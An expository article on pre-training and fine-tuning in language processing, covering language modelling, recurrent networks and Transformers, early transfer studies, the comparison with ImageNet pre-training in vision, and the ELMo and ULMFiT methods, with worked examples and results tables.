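# Pre-training and Fine-tuning in Language Processing, and the Claim of an "ImageNet Moment"

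## What pre-training and fine-tuning are

Researchers build most modern systems for processing human language in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns from a large body of text, without reference to any particular task. In fine-tuning, researchers train the same network further on a smaller set of examples of the task it will do. In 2018 the method took hold in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text and speech, when four systems, ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT, set new records on many language tasks. Some researchers likened that year to the moment when computer vision began reusing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

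### Scarce labels and plentiful text

Sentiment classification can mean deciding from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film. The ordinary way to teach a neural network this task, called training from scratch, uses reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. The network is a long chain of calculations governed by numerical settings called weights, which start at random values. For each marked review, the training procedure compares the network's answer with the human label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

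Training on labelled examples works well when there are many of them, but somebody has to write the labels. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) had 10,662 labelled reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, most of them a single sentence long, and 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon that they could use without labels. A network with many weights can memorise a few thousand examples and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting, so it would be useful to learn from the 7.9 million reviews as well.

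The general name for this is transfer learning, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their NLP textbook, define as acquiring knowledge from one task or domain and applying it to a new one. The knowledge comes from the source task and is applied to the target task. When the source is a general pre-training stage, people usually call the target a downstream task. Downstream tasks include classifying sentiment, detecting paraphrases, and picking out the names of people and places.

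A pre-trained network has no output for labels such as "positive" or "negative", so its users add a small new layer called the task head. The network turns each piece of the input text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and reworks those vectors layer by layer. The vectors at a given layer are the network's representation of the text. To classify the review "entirely predictable and lacks energy", the head takes a single vector of d numbers that stands for the whole review and multiplies it by a grid of weights with d rows and three columns, for positive, negative and neutral. The softmax function then turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the original BERT, d was 768, so a three-way head adds 2,304 weights to a network of about 100 million, and only the added weights have to start from random values.

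Developers can hold the other 100 million weights fixed and train only the new part, using the pre-trained vectors as frozen features. Or they can let the labelled examples adjust the pre-trained weights too, which is what fine-tuning means here. Jurafsky and Martin's *Large Language Models* (2026), another chapter of the book, also uses the word for further training a model to predict words in new material, such as legal or medical text.

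### Learning by predicting the next word

The source task in most of this work is language modelling, which means predicting the next token from those before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good one gives "blue" a higher probability than "refrigerator". The chain rule of probability links these single predictions to the probability of a whole text w₁, …, w_T, which is the product of the probabilities of each token given its predecessors. Products of many probabilities soon become too small for a computer to store, so in practice one adds logarithms:

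log p(w₁, …, w_T) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this sum as large as possible over the training text. Programmers usually flip the sign and average over tokens, which gives a loss to minimise. The true next token adds 0.69 to the total before averaging if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

Nobody has to label the text, because the next word in it is the correct answer for each prediction. Researchers therefore call this training self-supervised. After each prediction, the procedure supplies the true word, whatever the model guessed, and moves on to the next position.

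Learning to predict words can help a model with film reviews because predicting well requires other kinds of knowledge. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" takes some information about categories, and completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic. A model can also learn unwelcome associations, such as linking professors with men if its training text often includes "The professor said that he".

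The standard score for a language model is its perplexity on text it did not train on, and lower is better. Perplexity is the Nth root of the inverse of the probability the model gives to a text of N tokens, which equals e raised to the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through a toy language with three words, "red", "blue" and "green". Model A gives each word a probability of 1/3, so its perplexity on any text is 3, the number of equally likely choices. Model B gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the test text "red red red red blue", B's probability is 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and its perplexity is 0.04096 to the power −1/5, or about 1.89, which is better than A's. But on "blue blue blue blue red", B has a perplexity of about 6.6, more than twice A's, because a confident model scores badly when the text differs from what it learned.

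Perplexity is much higher on real text. After training on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, a model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962 on other text from the newspaper, one that used the previous word had 170, and one that used the previous two words had 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a downstream task, although Jurafsky and Martin say the two usually go together.

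### Recurrent networks and Transformers

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the new token and the previous state. That state can in principle carry information from the beginning of the text, but it tends to carry mostly recent information. Jurafsky and Martin's *RNNs and LSTMs* (2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To predict "were", the network must retain the plural "flights" past the nearer singular "airline". Long texts also make training difficult, because the error signal is multiplied at every step as it passes backwards and often shrinks to nothing. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second running vector, the context, controlled by learned gates. Each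 gate multiplies a vector by numbers close to 0 or 1. A forget gate erases parts of the old context, an add gate selects what to write into it, and an output gate selects what the current step needs.

The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, replaces the step-by-step state with self-attention. A layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token available to it, which gives one score per token, and divides the scores by the square root of the key length, dₖ. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted average of the values. This is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V when the vectors are stacked into matrices Q, K and V. Self-attention lets "were" draw on "flights" in one step, however many words separate them. A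 layer runs several such calculations in parallel, each also called a "head", and a full model stacks many layers. The original BERT had 12 layers of 12 heads.

A Transformer can be a decoder or an encoder, depending on how much of the text each token can draw on. In a decoder, such as GPT, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. A decoder can therefore train on next-token prediction and write text one token at a time. In an encoder, such as BERT, every token draws on the whole text. This helps with labelling a complete text, but it makes next-token prediction pointless because the answer is in the input. Encoders instead train by masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Some systems join an encoder to a decoder,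 mostly for tasks such as translation, where input and output can differ in length and order.

### Transfer before 2018

A rough timeline in the teaching slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* dates "Contextual Word Embeddings and Pretraining" to 2018. The idea is older, and earlier attempts show fairly well what was missing.

The most widespread form of transfer was the word vector. Methods such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe learned one fixed vector for each word in the vocabulary from raw text, and developers loaded these vectors into the first layer of a new network. In The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), Sebastian Ruder put the typical benefit at two to three percentage points on tasks with limited training data. He said the main weakness was that developers still had to train every layer above the first from scratch. Because "bass" has the same vector whether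 it means the fish or the instrument, the upper layers have to learn from a few thousand labelled examples which meaning is intended.

Dai and Le tried transferring the whole network. They pre-trained an LSTM on unlabelled documents, either with ordinary language modelling or as what they called a sequence autoencoder, which read a document into a single vector and then had to reproduce the document from it. After roughly 500,000 training steps, they copied the word vectors and LSTM weights into a classifier and trained all of it on labelled documents, stopping once the error on held-out examples began to rise. The table gives their error rates on four test sets.

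| Task | Labelled training documents | LSTM from scratch | After language modelling | After autoencoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 25,000 | 13.50% | 7.64% | 7.24% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | about 8,500 | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups (topic of an email) | 11,293 | 18.0% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| DBpedia (type of encyclopedia entry) | 560,000 | 13.64% | 1.50% | 2.34% |

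On IMDB the error fell by almost half, and the autoencoder version beat the previous best result of 7.42%. The paper's results table lists an error of 7.64% for the language-modelling version, but its running text gives 8.98%. Word vectors learned from the same reviews reduced the error to 10.00% on their own, so more than half of the improvement came from the first layer.

Part of the remaining benefit seems to have come from easier training rather than knowledge of language. Without pre-training, enlarging the network made Dai and Le's LSTMs break down on long documents, but with pre-training it had little effect. The DBpedia results also suggest this. Labels there were plentiful, yet the LSTM trained from scratch did very badly. Simply applying the label at every step of the text cut its error to 1.32% without any pre-training, slightly lower than the error with language-model pre-training.

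On Rotten Tomatoes, pre-training on the small data set's own text did not help. When Dai and Le pre-trained the autoencoder on unlabelled IMDB reviews, the error dropped to 18.6%, and with 7.9 million Amazon reviews it dropped to 16.7%. Another group reached 14.6% using labels on 215,154 additional phrases, so the unlabelled text gave a good part of the improvement that the extra labels did. But the text that helped came from film reviews, like the task's own data. Ruder judged in 2018 that the 2015 work had left open whether one pre-trained language model could serve many tasks.

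*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied the approach to recurrent encoder-decoder networks. It initialized the encoder's word vectors and first LSTM layer from a language model trained on text from the input side, and the decoder's from one trained on text from the output side.

The most discouraging evidence came from Mou, Meng and colleagues' *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (2016). They trained a network on a large labelled task and moved its weights to a small one, sometimes closely related, sometimes not. Transfer from a classifier trained on IMDB reviews raised accuracy on a small set of other film reviews from 75.1% to 81.4%. It did not help with sorting questions by whether they ask for a place, a number and so on (90.4%, against 90.8% without transfer). Similarly, training on SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs labelled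 for whether one sentence follows from the other, raised accuracy by about six points on a smaller data set of the same kind but did not help with paraphrase detection (68.8% against 69.0%).

Mou and colleagues also froze the transferred layers to test how useful the features were on their own. Accuracy on question classification fell to 55.6%. On paraphrase detection it was 66.4%, slightly below the score from always giving the more common answer. Only the word vectors transferred to unrelated tasks, raising question classification accuracy to 93.2% when transferred alone. A better source model was not always a better starting point. The SNLI network transferred best after its second pass through the data, well before its own accuracy peaked, and Mou and colleagues had no explanation for this.

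These were small networks, with layers of 100 units, and all the source tasks had human labels. The use of labeled tasks probably matters a good deal, because learning to separate good reviews from bad ones doesn't reward a network for features that distinguish a question about a place from a question about a number. Next-token prediction rewards a network for learning almost any regularity in the text, and the supply of examples is practically unlimited. The systems of 2018 relied on this approach and trained on far more text.

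### The two-stage recipe

The details differ from system to system, but the general procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect a large body of raw text, split it into tokens, and choose a network (an LSTM or a Transformer) and a prediction task, such as next-token or masked-token prediction.
2. Starting from random weights, train the whole network on that prediction task. The result is the base model.
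3. Pick a downstream task and gather labelled examples of it, setting some aside for validation and testing.
4. Remove the layer that predicted tokens and attach a task head with random weights, sized to the number of possible answers.
5. Train on the labelled examples. Either adjust the head and some or all of the pre-trained weights together (fine-tuning), or adjust only the new part and leave the base model fixed (frozen features).
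6. Stop when the error on the validation examples starts to rise, and measure the final error on the test examples.
7. For another downstream task, go back to step 3 with the same base model.

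## The comparison with ImageNet

Computer vision used a version of pre-training and fine-tuning several years before NLP did. Its base models learned from labelled photographs instead of raw text, most of them from the same collection, ImageNet. In 2018 Ruder argued in The Gradient that language modelling could do for text what ImageNet had done for images. Researchers have measured the effects of ImageNet pre-training on vision in some detail, and their results help in judging his argument.

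### ImageNet and the reuse of its weights

ImageNet dates from 2009, and an annual contest soon made it the standard test of object recognition. The contest's training set has 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "leopard", "vase" or "sandwich". Crowd workers supplied most of the labels, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific.

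Contest entries could make five guesses per picture, and the top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered an eight-layer convolutional network, now called AlexNet. Most layers in such a network slide small grids of weights across the image, so they can detect the same pattern anywhere in it. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) reports that this was 10.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Ruder gives the lead as 41%, which is the same gap divided by the runner-up's error.

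Few vision tasks come with a million labelled images, so researchers tried reusing the trained weights for other tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet, froze every weight, and fed the vectors from its last hidden layers to simple classifiers for other tasks. With 30 training images per category, this method reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of pictures of about 100 kinds of object. The best earlier method, which combined several hand-designed features, reached 84.3%. The same features also worked for recognising scenes such as diners and stadiums, a task rather unlike naming objects, with 40.9% accuracy against 38.0%.

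With a single training image per category, accuracy on Caltech-101 was 33.0%. Ruder cites this study when he says that fine-tuning from ImageNet gave good performance with as little as one example per category. That is too generous, since 33.0% is far above chance but hardly good, and Donahue and colleagues did no fine-tuning. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives better evidence for learning from few labels. On a harder dataset with 256 categories, a new softmax layer on top of ImageNet features needed only six images per category to beat the best earlier method, which used 60.

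Yosinski, Clune and colleagues then looked at which layers transfer, in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split ImageNet's classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If this new network is as accurate as one trained only on B, the copied layers are general, meaning they serve both tasks equally well. Layers one and two were almost perfectly general. The first layer of nearly every image network learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever its task. Accuracy slipped at layer three and fell further from layer four onwards.

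Part of that fall came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during joint training. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower layers of the B network and retrained the upper ones on B. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, because the upper layers could not recover the fit alone. This separation accounts for most of the loss at layers three to five, and specialisation to A for most of it at six and seven. The loss also depended on how similar the tasks were. It reached 8% by the last layer with random halves, but 25% with man-made things in one half and natural things in the other.

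When the copied layers kept learning, the new network beat one trained on B alone by 1.6% on average, even though B had about 645,000 images. A control network with the same total training time did not show this gain, so the copied layers had kept something learned from A after fine-tuning.

The remaining question is what makes ImageNet produce useful features. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros pre-trained AlexNet on reduced versions of the data set and fine-tuned it to find objects in PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object marked. They scored each network by mean average precision, a number out of 100 that rises when the network finds more of the marked objects and falls when it raises false alarms.

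| Pre-training data | Score on PASCAL VOC detection |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 58.3 |
| Half the images in each class | 57.0 |
| A quarter of the images in each class | 54.6 |
| All images, with the 1,000 classes merged into 127 | 55.5 |
| Only classes that do not occur in PASCAL VOC | 57.8 |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 |

Most of the benefit remained after every cut. Huh and colleagues had no explanation, and they warned that they had used only AlexNet and that their target tasks might be too similar to ImageNet. Later work with more data found small gains. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021), pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, raised the detection score on the COCO dataset from 42.9 to 44.3. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) used 300 million images with 18,000 labels and found that the gain came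 from the extra images, not the extra labels.

### Ruder's argument

The ULMFiT paper, *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018), had already called language modelling "the ideal source task and a counterpart of ImageNet for NLP". Ruder's essay in The Gradient makes the argument at greater length. Because he co-wrote the ULMFiT paper, the essay is partly a case for his own method.

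Ruder begins with word vectors, which he compares to a vision network whose only pre-trained knowledge is of edges. His remedy is to pre-train all the layers, which requires a suitable source task. He draws two conditions for such a task from the vision studies, though he admits that they only partly answer the question. The source data should be large, with millions of examples, and representative of the problems in the field. The size condition fits the results of Huh and colleagues rather badly, since pre-training on a quarter of ImageNet, or about 300,000 images, kept most of the benefit.

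Ruder then considers the size of each candidate. SQuAD, a question-answering set, has more than 100,000 questions about passages of text, SNLI is more than five times that size, and one English-French translation set has 40 million sentence pairs. There are also millions of automatically produced parse trees, which show the grammatical structure of sentences. The largest language-modelling benchmarks have a billion words, and language modelling can also use any other text. Ruder thinks that all of these are large enough or could become so, so the choice between them depends on how representative they are.

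He argues largely from an example. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model needs to know which adjectives describe food and that "but" signals a contrast with "poor". He adds that earlier studies had found language models sensitive to long-distance dependencies, hierarchical structure and sentiment, and better at syntactic tasks than autoencoders. Data sets for inference, by contrast, contain cues left by annotators that allow a model to guess the label without reading both sentences. Raw text is also free, which matters because more than 4,500 languages have over 1,000 speakers each and few of them have labelled data.

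This is plausible, but nobody had measured representativeness. Of the candidate tasks, translation is the one Ruder does least to rule out. Translating a sentence also requires knowledge of grammar and word meaning. The advantages he and Howard stress for language modelling are practical, since text for it is almost unlimited and a pre-trained model adapts easily to the peculiarities of a new task.

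Ruder also cites the results of 2018 as "overwhelming empirical proof". ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT had set records in classification, question answering, inference and other tasks, with ELMo often 10–20% better than the previous best. These results are strong evidence that language modelling works as a source task, but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives. Howard and Ruder beat a system pre-trained on translation, but that system supplied frozen vectors to a new network while theirs fine-tuned the whole model, so the source task wasn't the only difference.

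From this Ruder concluded that within a year practitioners would "very likely" download pre-trained language models instead of word vectors. But he wrote that some common-sense knowledge is hard to learn from text alone, and that a single model may lack what certain tasks need, such as keeping track of the characters in a story. He also said that nobody understood well why such transfer works, in vision or in language, though he suggested that learning to predict each word might count as a separate task. By the end of the year BERT had appeared, and in *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018) he wrote that pre-trained language models were probably the year's most significant trend in the field.

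### How far the analogy holds

People labelled the images in ImageNet, but language models learn from unlabelled text. A literal ImageNet for language would be a large labelled dataset, and Mou and colleagues had already found that networks trained on one, SNLI, did not help with paraphrase detection. In vision, by contrast, features learned without labels were still somewhat worse than those learned with them. *Cross and Learn* (2018) reports that features trained with ImageNet's labels scored 78.2 on classifying PASCAL VOC images, against 72.5 for Jigsaw++, a label-free method, although the two scored almost the same on detection. Vision has since moved towards the approach used for language. iBOT and DINOv2, described in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), learn from enormous numbers of unlabelled images, partly by predicting hidden portions of them.

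A more serious difficulty is that ImageNet pre-training was less necessary than people thought. Ruder repeated the view that doing without it was "now considered foolhardy". Later the same year, in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained a standard object detector on COCO's 118,000 photographs, starting either from ImageNet weights or from random ones. They changed only the normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and the length of training. After 180,000 steps the pre-trained detector led by 40.3 to 36.8, but after 540,000 steps the one trained from scratch had caught up.

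He and colleagues then reduced the training set, each time choosing the training settings that suited the pre-trained detector.

| COCO training images | Pre-trained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Retuning the settings for the detector trained from scratch on 1,000 images raised its score only to 5.4. Pre-training also gave a higher score on PASCAL VOC (82.7 against 77.6), which has about 15,000 training images but fewer marked objects in each. So on these tasks pre-training improved accuracy only when labels were scarce, though it shortened training when they were plentiful. It saved less computation overall than the shorter training suggests, because the extra training from scratch took roughly as much computation as the ImageNet stage.

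The same may well be partly true of language. Dai and Le's classifier for DBpedia, where labels were plentiful, did as well without pre-training once they had fixed a training problem. But many language data sets have only a few thousand labels, and pre-training helped the detectors most at that scale. He and colleagues also point out that learning to name a picture's subject teaches a network little about where objects are. Their detectors trained from scratch were about a point better under scoring that required tightly placed boxes. If next-word prediction is closer to its downstream tasks than object naming is to detection, pre-training should help more in language than it did in detection.

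Howard and Ruder also expected that better language models would give better downstream results. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested the equivalent idea in vision, that networks with higher ImageNet scores transfer better, using 16 networks and 12 image data sets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 with frozen features, 0.96 after fine-tuning, and 0.55 when the same network designs were trained from scratch on each task.

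Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and data set, though sometimes only slightly. The best network identified car models with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and for aircraft the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car data set does, but it sorts them into ten broad types, while the car data set has 196 models. Pre-training still saved a great deal of time, as fine-tuned networks got close to their best results in about a seventeenth of the steps. The near-perfect correlation for frozen features held only when all 16 networks had the same training settings, because some common training techniques that slightly raised ImageNet accuracy made those features much worse for other tasks.

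Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noted that all 12 of those data sets, like ImageNet, consisted of images collected from the web. They chose six other data sets assembled for practical purposes, such as diagnosing eye disease, and fine-tuned 19 networks on each. Among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, ten more points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six tasks, about one point on identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, and about three on classifying images of proteins in cells. The tasks were not too easy to show a difference, since on the eye-disease images, training on varied copies of the pictures and on additional data improved the results when newer networks did not.

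Even so, data that resembles the target task is not always the better source for pre-training. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), networks pre-trained on ImageNet classified camera-trap images more accurately than networks pre-trained on Snapshot Serengeti, which is much closer to the test images in style and content. This gives some support to Ruder's preference for breadth. The benefit of ImageNet pre-training may disappear for images that are very different from ordinary photographs. *USB Gym* (2026) found no detectable difference between ImageNet weights and random ones for three networks that outline structures in ultrasound images, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good.

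### Five meanings of "general"

People who call pre-trained language models general or universal can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

1. One recipe works for many tasks. Howard and Ruder claimed this most explicitly. They called their method universal because it handled data sets of different sizes and label types with a single architecture and training process, and needed neither custom features nor extra documents or labels from the task's own domain. They wrote that it could apply to any task in NLP, but all six of their data sets were for text classification.

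2. One set of weights helps many tasks. This is a stronger claim, because a recipe can work everywhere and still need a new base model each time, as it did when Dai and Le pre-trained on each task's own documents. Howard and Ruder started every classifier from a model pre-trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Ruder's essay makes the claim for ELMo and GPT as well, across a wider range of tasks.

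3. A few labelled examples are enough. According to the abstract of the ULMFiT paper, 100 labelled examples matched training from scratch on 100 times as many. The body of the paper adds that this was on IMDB reviews and also required 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Without those, the method matched training on ten times as many. Ruder wrote more broadly of good performance from hundreds of examples.

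4. The gains hold in new domains and languages, and on data unlike the training examples. As Fang and colleagues point out, adapting a model to a new task with labelled examples from it is different from running a finished model on unfamiliar data. Howard and Ruder expected their target texts to differ from Wikipedia and added a training stage to deal with that. They didn't claim that a finished classifier would stay accurate on other kinds of text. For languages with little data, Ruder described a prospect and reported no result.

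5. The model understands language. Ruder didn't claim this, and described language modelling as "only a proxy to true language understanding". OpenAI's paper on GPT does have "Language Understanding" in its title, but researchers commonly use that phrase for a group of tasks that includes inference and question answering. A model can score well on those tasks by exploiting cues in the data, so a high score doesn't settle whether it understands the text.

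## Adapting recurrent language models: ELMo and ULMFiT

In early 2018, within weeks of each other, two groups published ways to reuse a whole language model instead of only its word vectors. ELMo passes features from the frozen language model to a separate network designed for the task. ULMFiT keeps training the language model itself until it works as a classifier. Both systems use LSTMs, although lists of early Transformers often include ELMo.

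### How ELMo mixes its layers

For ELMo, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two language models together on about 30 million sentences. The forward model is an ordinary language model, while the backward model runs over the sentence in reverse and predicts each token from the tokens after it. Training maximises the sum of both log probabilities over a text of N tokens:

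Σₖ [log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N)]

The forward and backward models share their token vectors and the softmax layer that makes predictions, but each has its own two LSTM layers. The token vectors depend only on spelling, so the model can produce them for words absent from the training data. Each token has three vectors. The first, h₀, comes from the token layer and ignores context. The other two, h₁ and h₂, come from the LSTM layers, and each joins a forward half to a backward half. For "bass" in "He plays bass in a jazz band", the forward half depends on "He plays bass" and the backward half on "bass in a jazz band", so h₁ and h₂ can differ between the instrument and the fish.

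Earlier systems of this kind passed on only the top layer. ELMo passes on a weighted sum of all three:

ELMoₖ = γ Σⱼ sⱼ hₖ,ⱼ

Here k is the token's position and j is the layer. A softmax produces the weights s₀, s₁ and s₂, and γ scales the result. Training on the task's labelled examples sets these four numbers, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the three layers represent "bass" with the made-up vectors h₀ = (1, 0), h₁ = (0, 2) and h₂ = (4, 2). If training on one task produces weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with γ = 0.5, the weighted sum is (1.4, 1.6) and the ELMo vector is (0.7, 0.8). Training on another task might favor the top layer, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and γ = 1, and the same three vectors would then produce (2.9, 1.8). Learning the weights separately for each task is useful because the lower LSTM layer is better for parts of speech and the upper one for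 word senses.

Most of ELMo's benefit doesn't depend on mixing its layers. On SQuAD's development set, the score was 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the top layer alone, 85.0 with a plain average of the layers and 85.2 with learned weights. When Peters and colleagues used only the top layer and left out the scale γ, results on SNLI fell well below those of the model without ELMo, and training failed completely on semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom.

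To add ELMo to an existing model, a developer appends the ELMo vector to the model's word vector xₖ. The combined vector [xₖ; ELMoₖ] goes into the first recurrent layer, and the rest of the design can stay the same. Adding a second mixture, with its own weights, to that layer's output improved results on SNLI and SQuAD but slightly lowered the score on semantic role labelling, from 84.7 to 84.3. ELMo set records on six tasks, but each task still needed its own network, which started from random weights.

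In most cases, Peters and colleagues trained ELMo's language model for one more epoch (one full pass) on the task's own training text, ignoring the labels, before freezing it. Perplexity fell from 72.1 to 16.8 on SNLI and from 158.2 to 52.0 on SQuAD's questions. The effect on task performance was much smaller. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, and accuracy on sentiment hardly changed.

### ULMFiT's three stages

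Howard and Ruder saw the separate task network as ELMo's weakness, since it needs a custom design and learns most of its weights from scratch. Their alternative, ULMFiT, adds only a small head to a standard three-layer LSTM language model and is trained in three stages.

1. Train the language model on general text, in their case Wikipedia. This is the expensive stage, but it happens only once.
2. Continue training it as a language model on the text of the downstream task, such as film reviews, without using the labels.
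3. Replace the layer that predicted words with a classifier head, and fine-tune the whole network on the labelled examples.

ULMFiT's classifier head has two new layers. Its input concatenates the LSTM's final state with the average and maximum of the earlier states, because the few words that determine a review's sentiment may appear anywhere in it. For their published test scores, Howard and Ruder trained a second classifier from a backward language model and averaged the two classifiers' predictions, which lowered the IMDb error from 5.30% to 4.58%.

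ULMFiT's stage two resembles the extra epoch that ELMo's language model got, but it made more difference. Without it, the final error on held-out IMDb reviews was 6.99%, compared with 5.00% for the full procedure. On TREC-6, a set of about 5,500 questions sorted into six types, ordinary fine-tuning in stage two did not help (6.54% error, against 6.38% without the stage). Stage two helped there only with two changes to the learning rate.

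The learning rate, η, controls how far each training step moves the weights θ. Each step moves them in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss J rises fastest: θ ← θ − η∇J. Usually every layer has the same η. In discriminative fine-tuning, Howard and Ruder gave each layer its own, reasoning that lower layers hold more general knowledge and need less change. They choose a rate for the last layer and divide it by 2.6 for each layer below. With 0.01 at the top of three layers, the middle one gets 0.0038 and the bottom one 0.0015. They found the factor 2.6 by experiment, and it suits a shallow network. In a 12-layer network, the bottom layer's rate would be about one 37,000th of the top layer's, which is almost the same as freezing it.

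Their other change concerns how the rate varies over time. In a slanted triangular schedule, the rate climbs quickly in a straight line and then declines slowly:

ηₜ = η_max × (1 + p × (ratio − 1)) / ratio

The quantity p rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. Howard and Ruder let it rise for the first tenth of training (cut_frac = 0.1) and set ratio to 32, so the lowest learning rate is 1/32 of the highest. With 1,000 steps and a maximum rate of 0.01, the peak comes at step 100. At step t, p is t/100 up to the peak and 1 − (t − 100)/900 afterwards. At step 50, p is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01 × 16.5/32, or about 0.0052.

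| Step | p | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0052 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 325 | 0.75 | 0.0076 |
| 550 | 0.5 | 0.0052 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The short rise in the learning rate should move the weights quickly to a promising region, and the long decline should then refine them. The usual schedule for fine-tuning BERT has nearly the same shape. The rate rises over the first 10% of steps and then falls linearly to zero, though its peak is only 0.00002.

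### Catastrophic forgetting

Howard and Ruder designed these techniques, and a third called gradual unfreezing, to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from one task when it trains on another. Researchers knew of the problem long before language-model pre-training. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, and then the 17 that involve adding two. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero after 15.

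This happens because a network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Training on the new sums changes those weights to fit the new sums, and the loss doesn't penalize forgetting the old answers. But French also reports that in fields with a lot of internal structure, catastrophic interference disappeared when the network had first trained on a random sample from the field.

Fine-tuning carries the same risk. The head starts with random weights, so the first errors are large, and correcting them can damage the pre-trained layers. Gradual unfreezing limits the damage by training only the last layer for the first epoch, adding the next layer down for the second, and so on until the whole network is training.

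Howard and Ruder's direct evidence of forgetting is a set of error curves on held-out IMDb reviews. When they fine-tuned all layers at once, the error was lowest after the first epoch and then rose. With their method, it stayed level or fell until late in training. They attribute the rise to overfitting and to the loss of pre-trained knowledge. The curves can't distinguish between these causes, and Howard and Ruder did not check whether the network could still predict words.

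Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, did check BERT for this kind of forgetting. They fine-tuned its 24-layer version to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text while restoring the original weights one layer at a time from the top. Restoring about ten layers usually brought back its ability to predict words, so the forgetting was mostly in the upper layers. Runs that learned the task well also forgot, but much less. Other runs failed to learn the task at all because gradients in the lower layers had shrunk almost to nothing, and the forgetting was a symptom of that failure. BERT's lower layers kept their knowledge without gradual unfreezing, so the technique looks less necessary, at least at BERT's very low learning rates.

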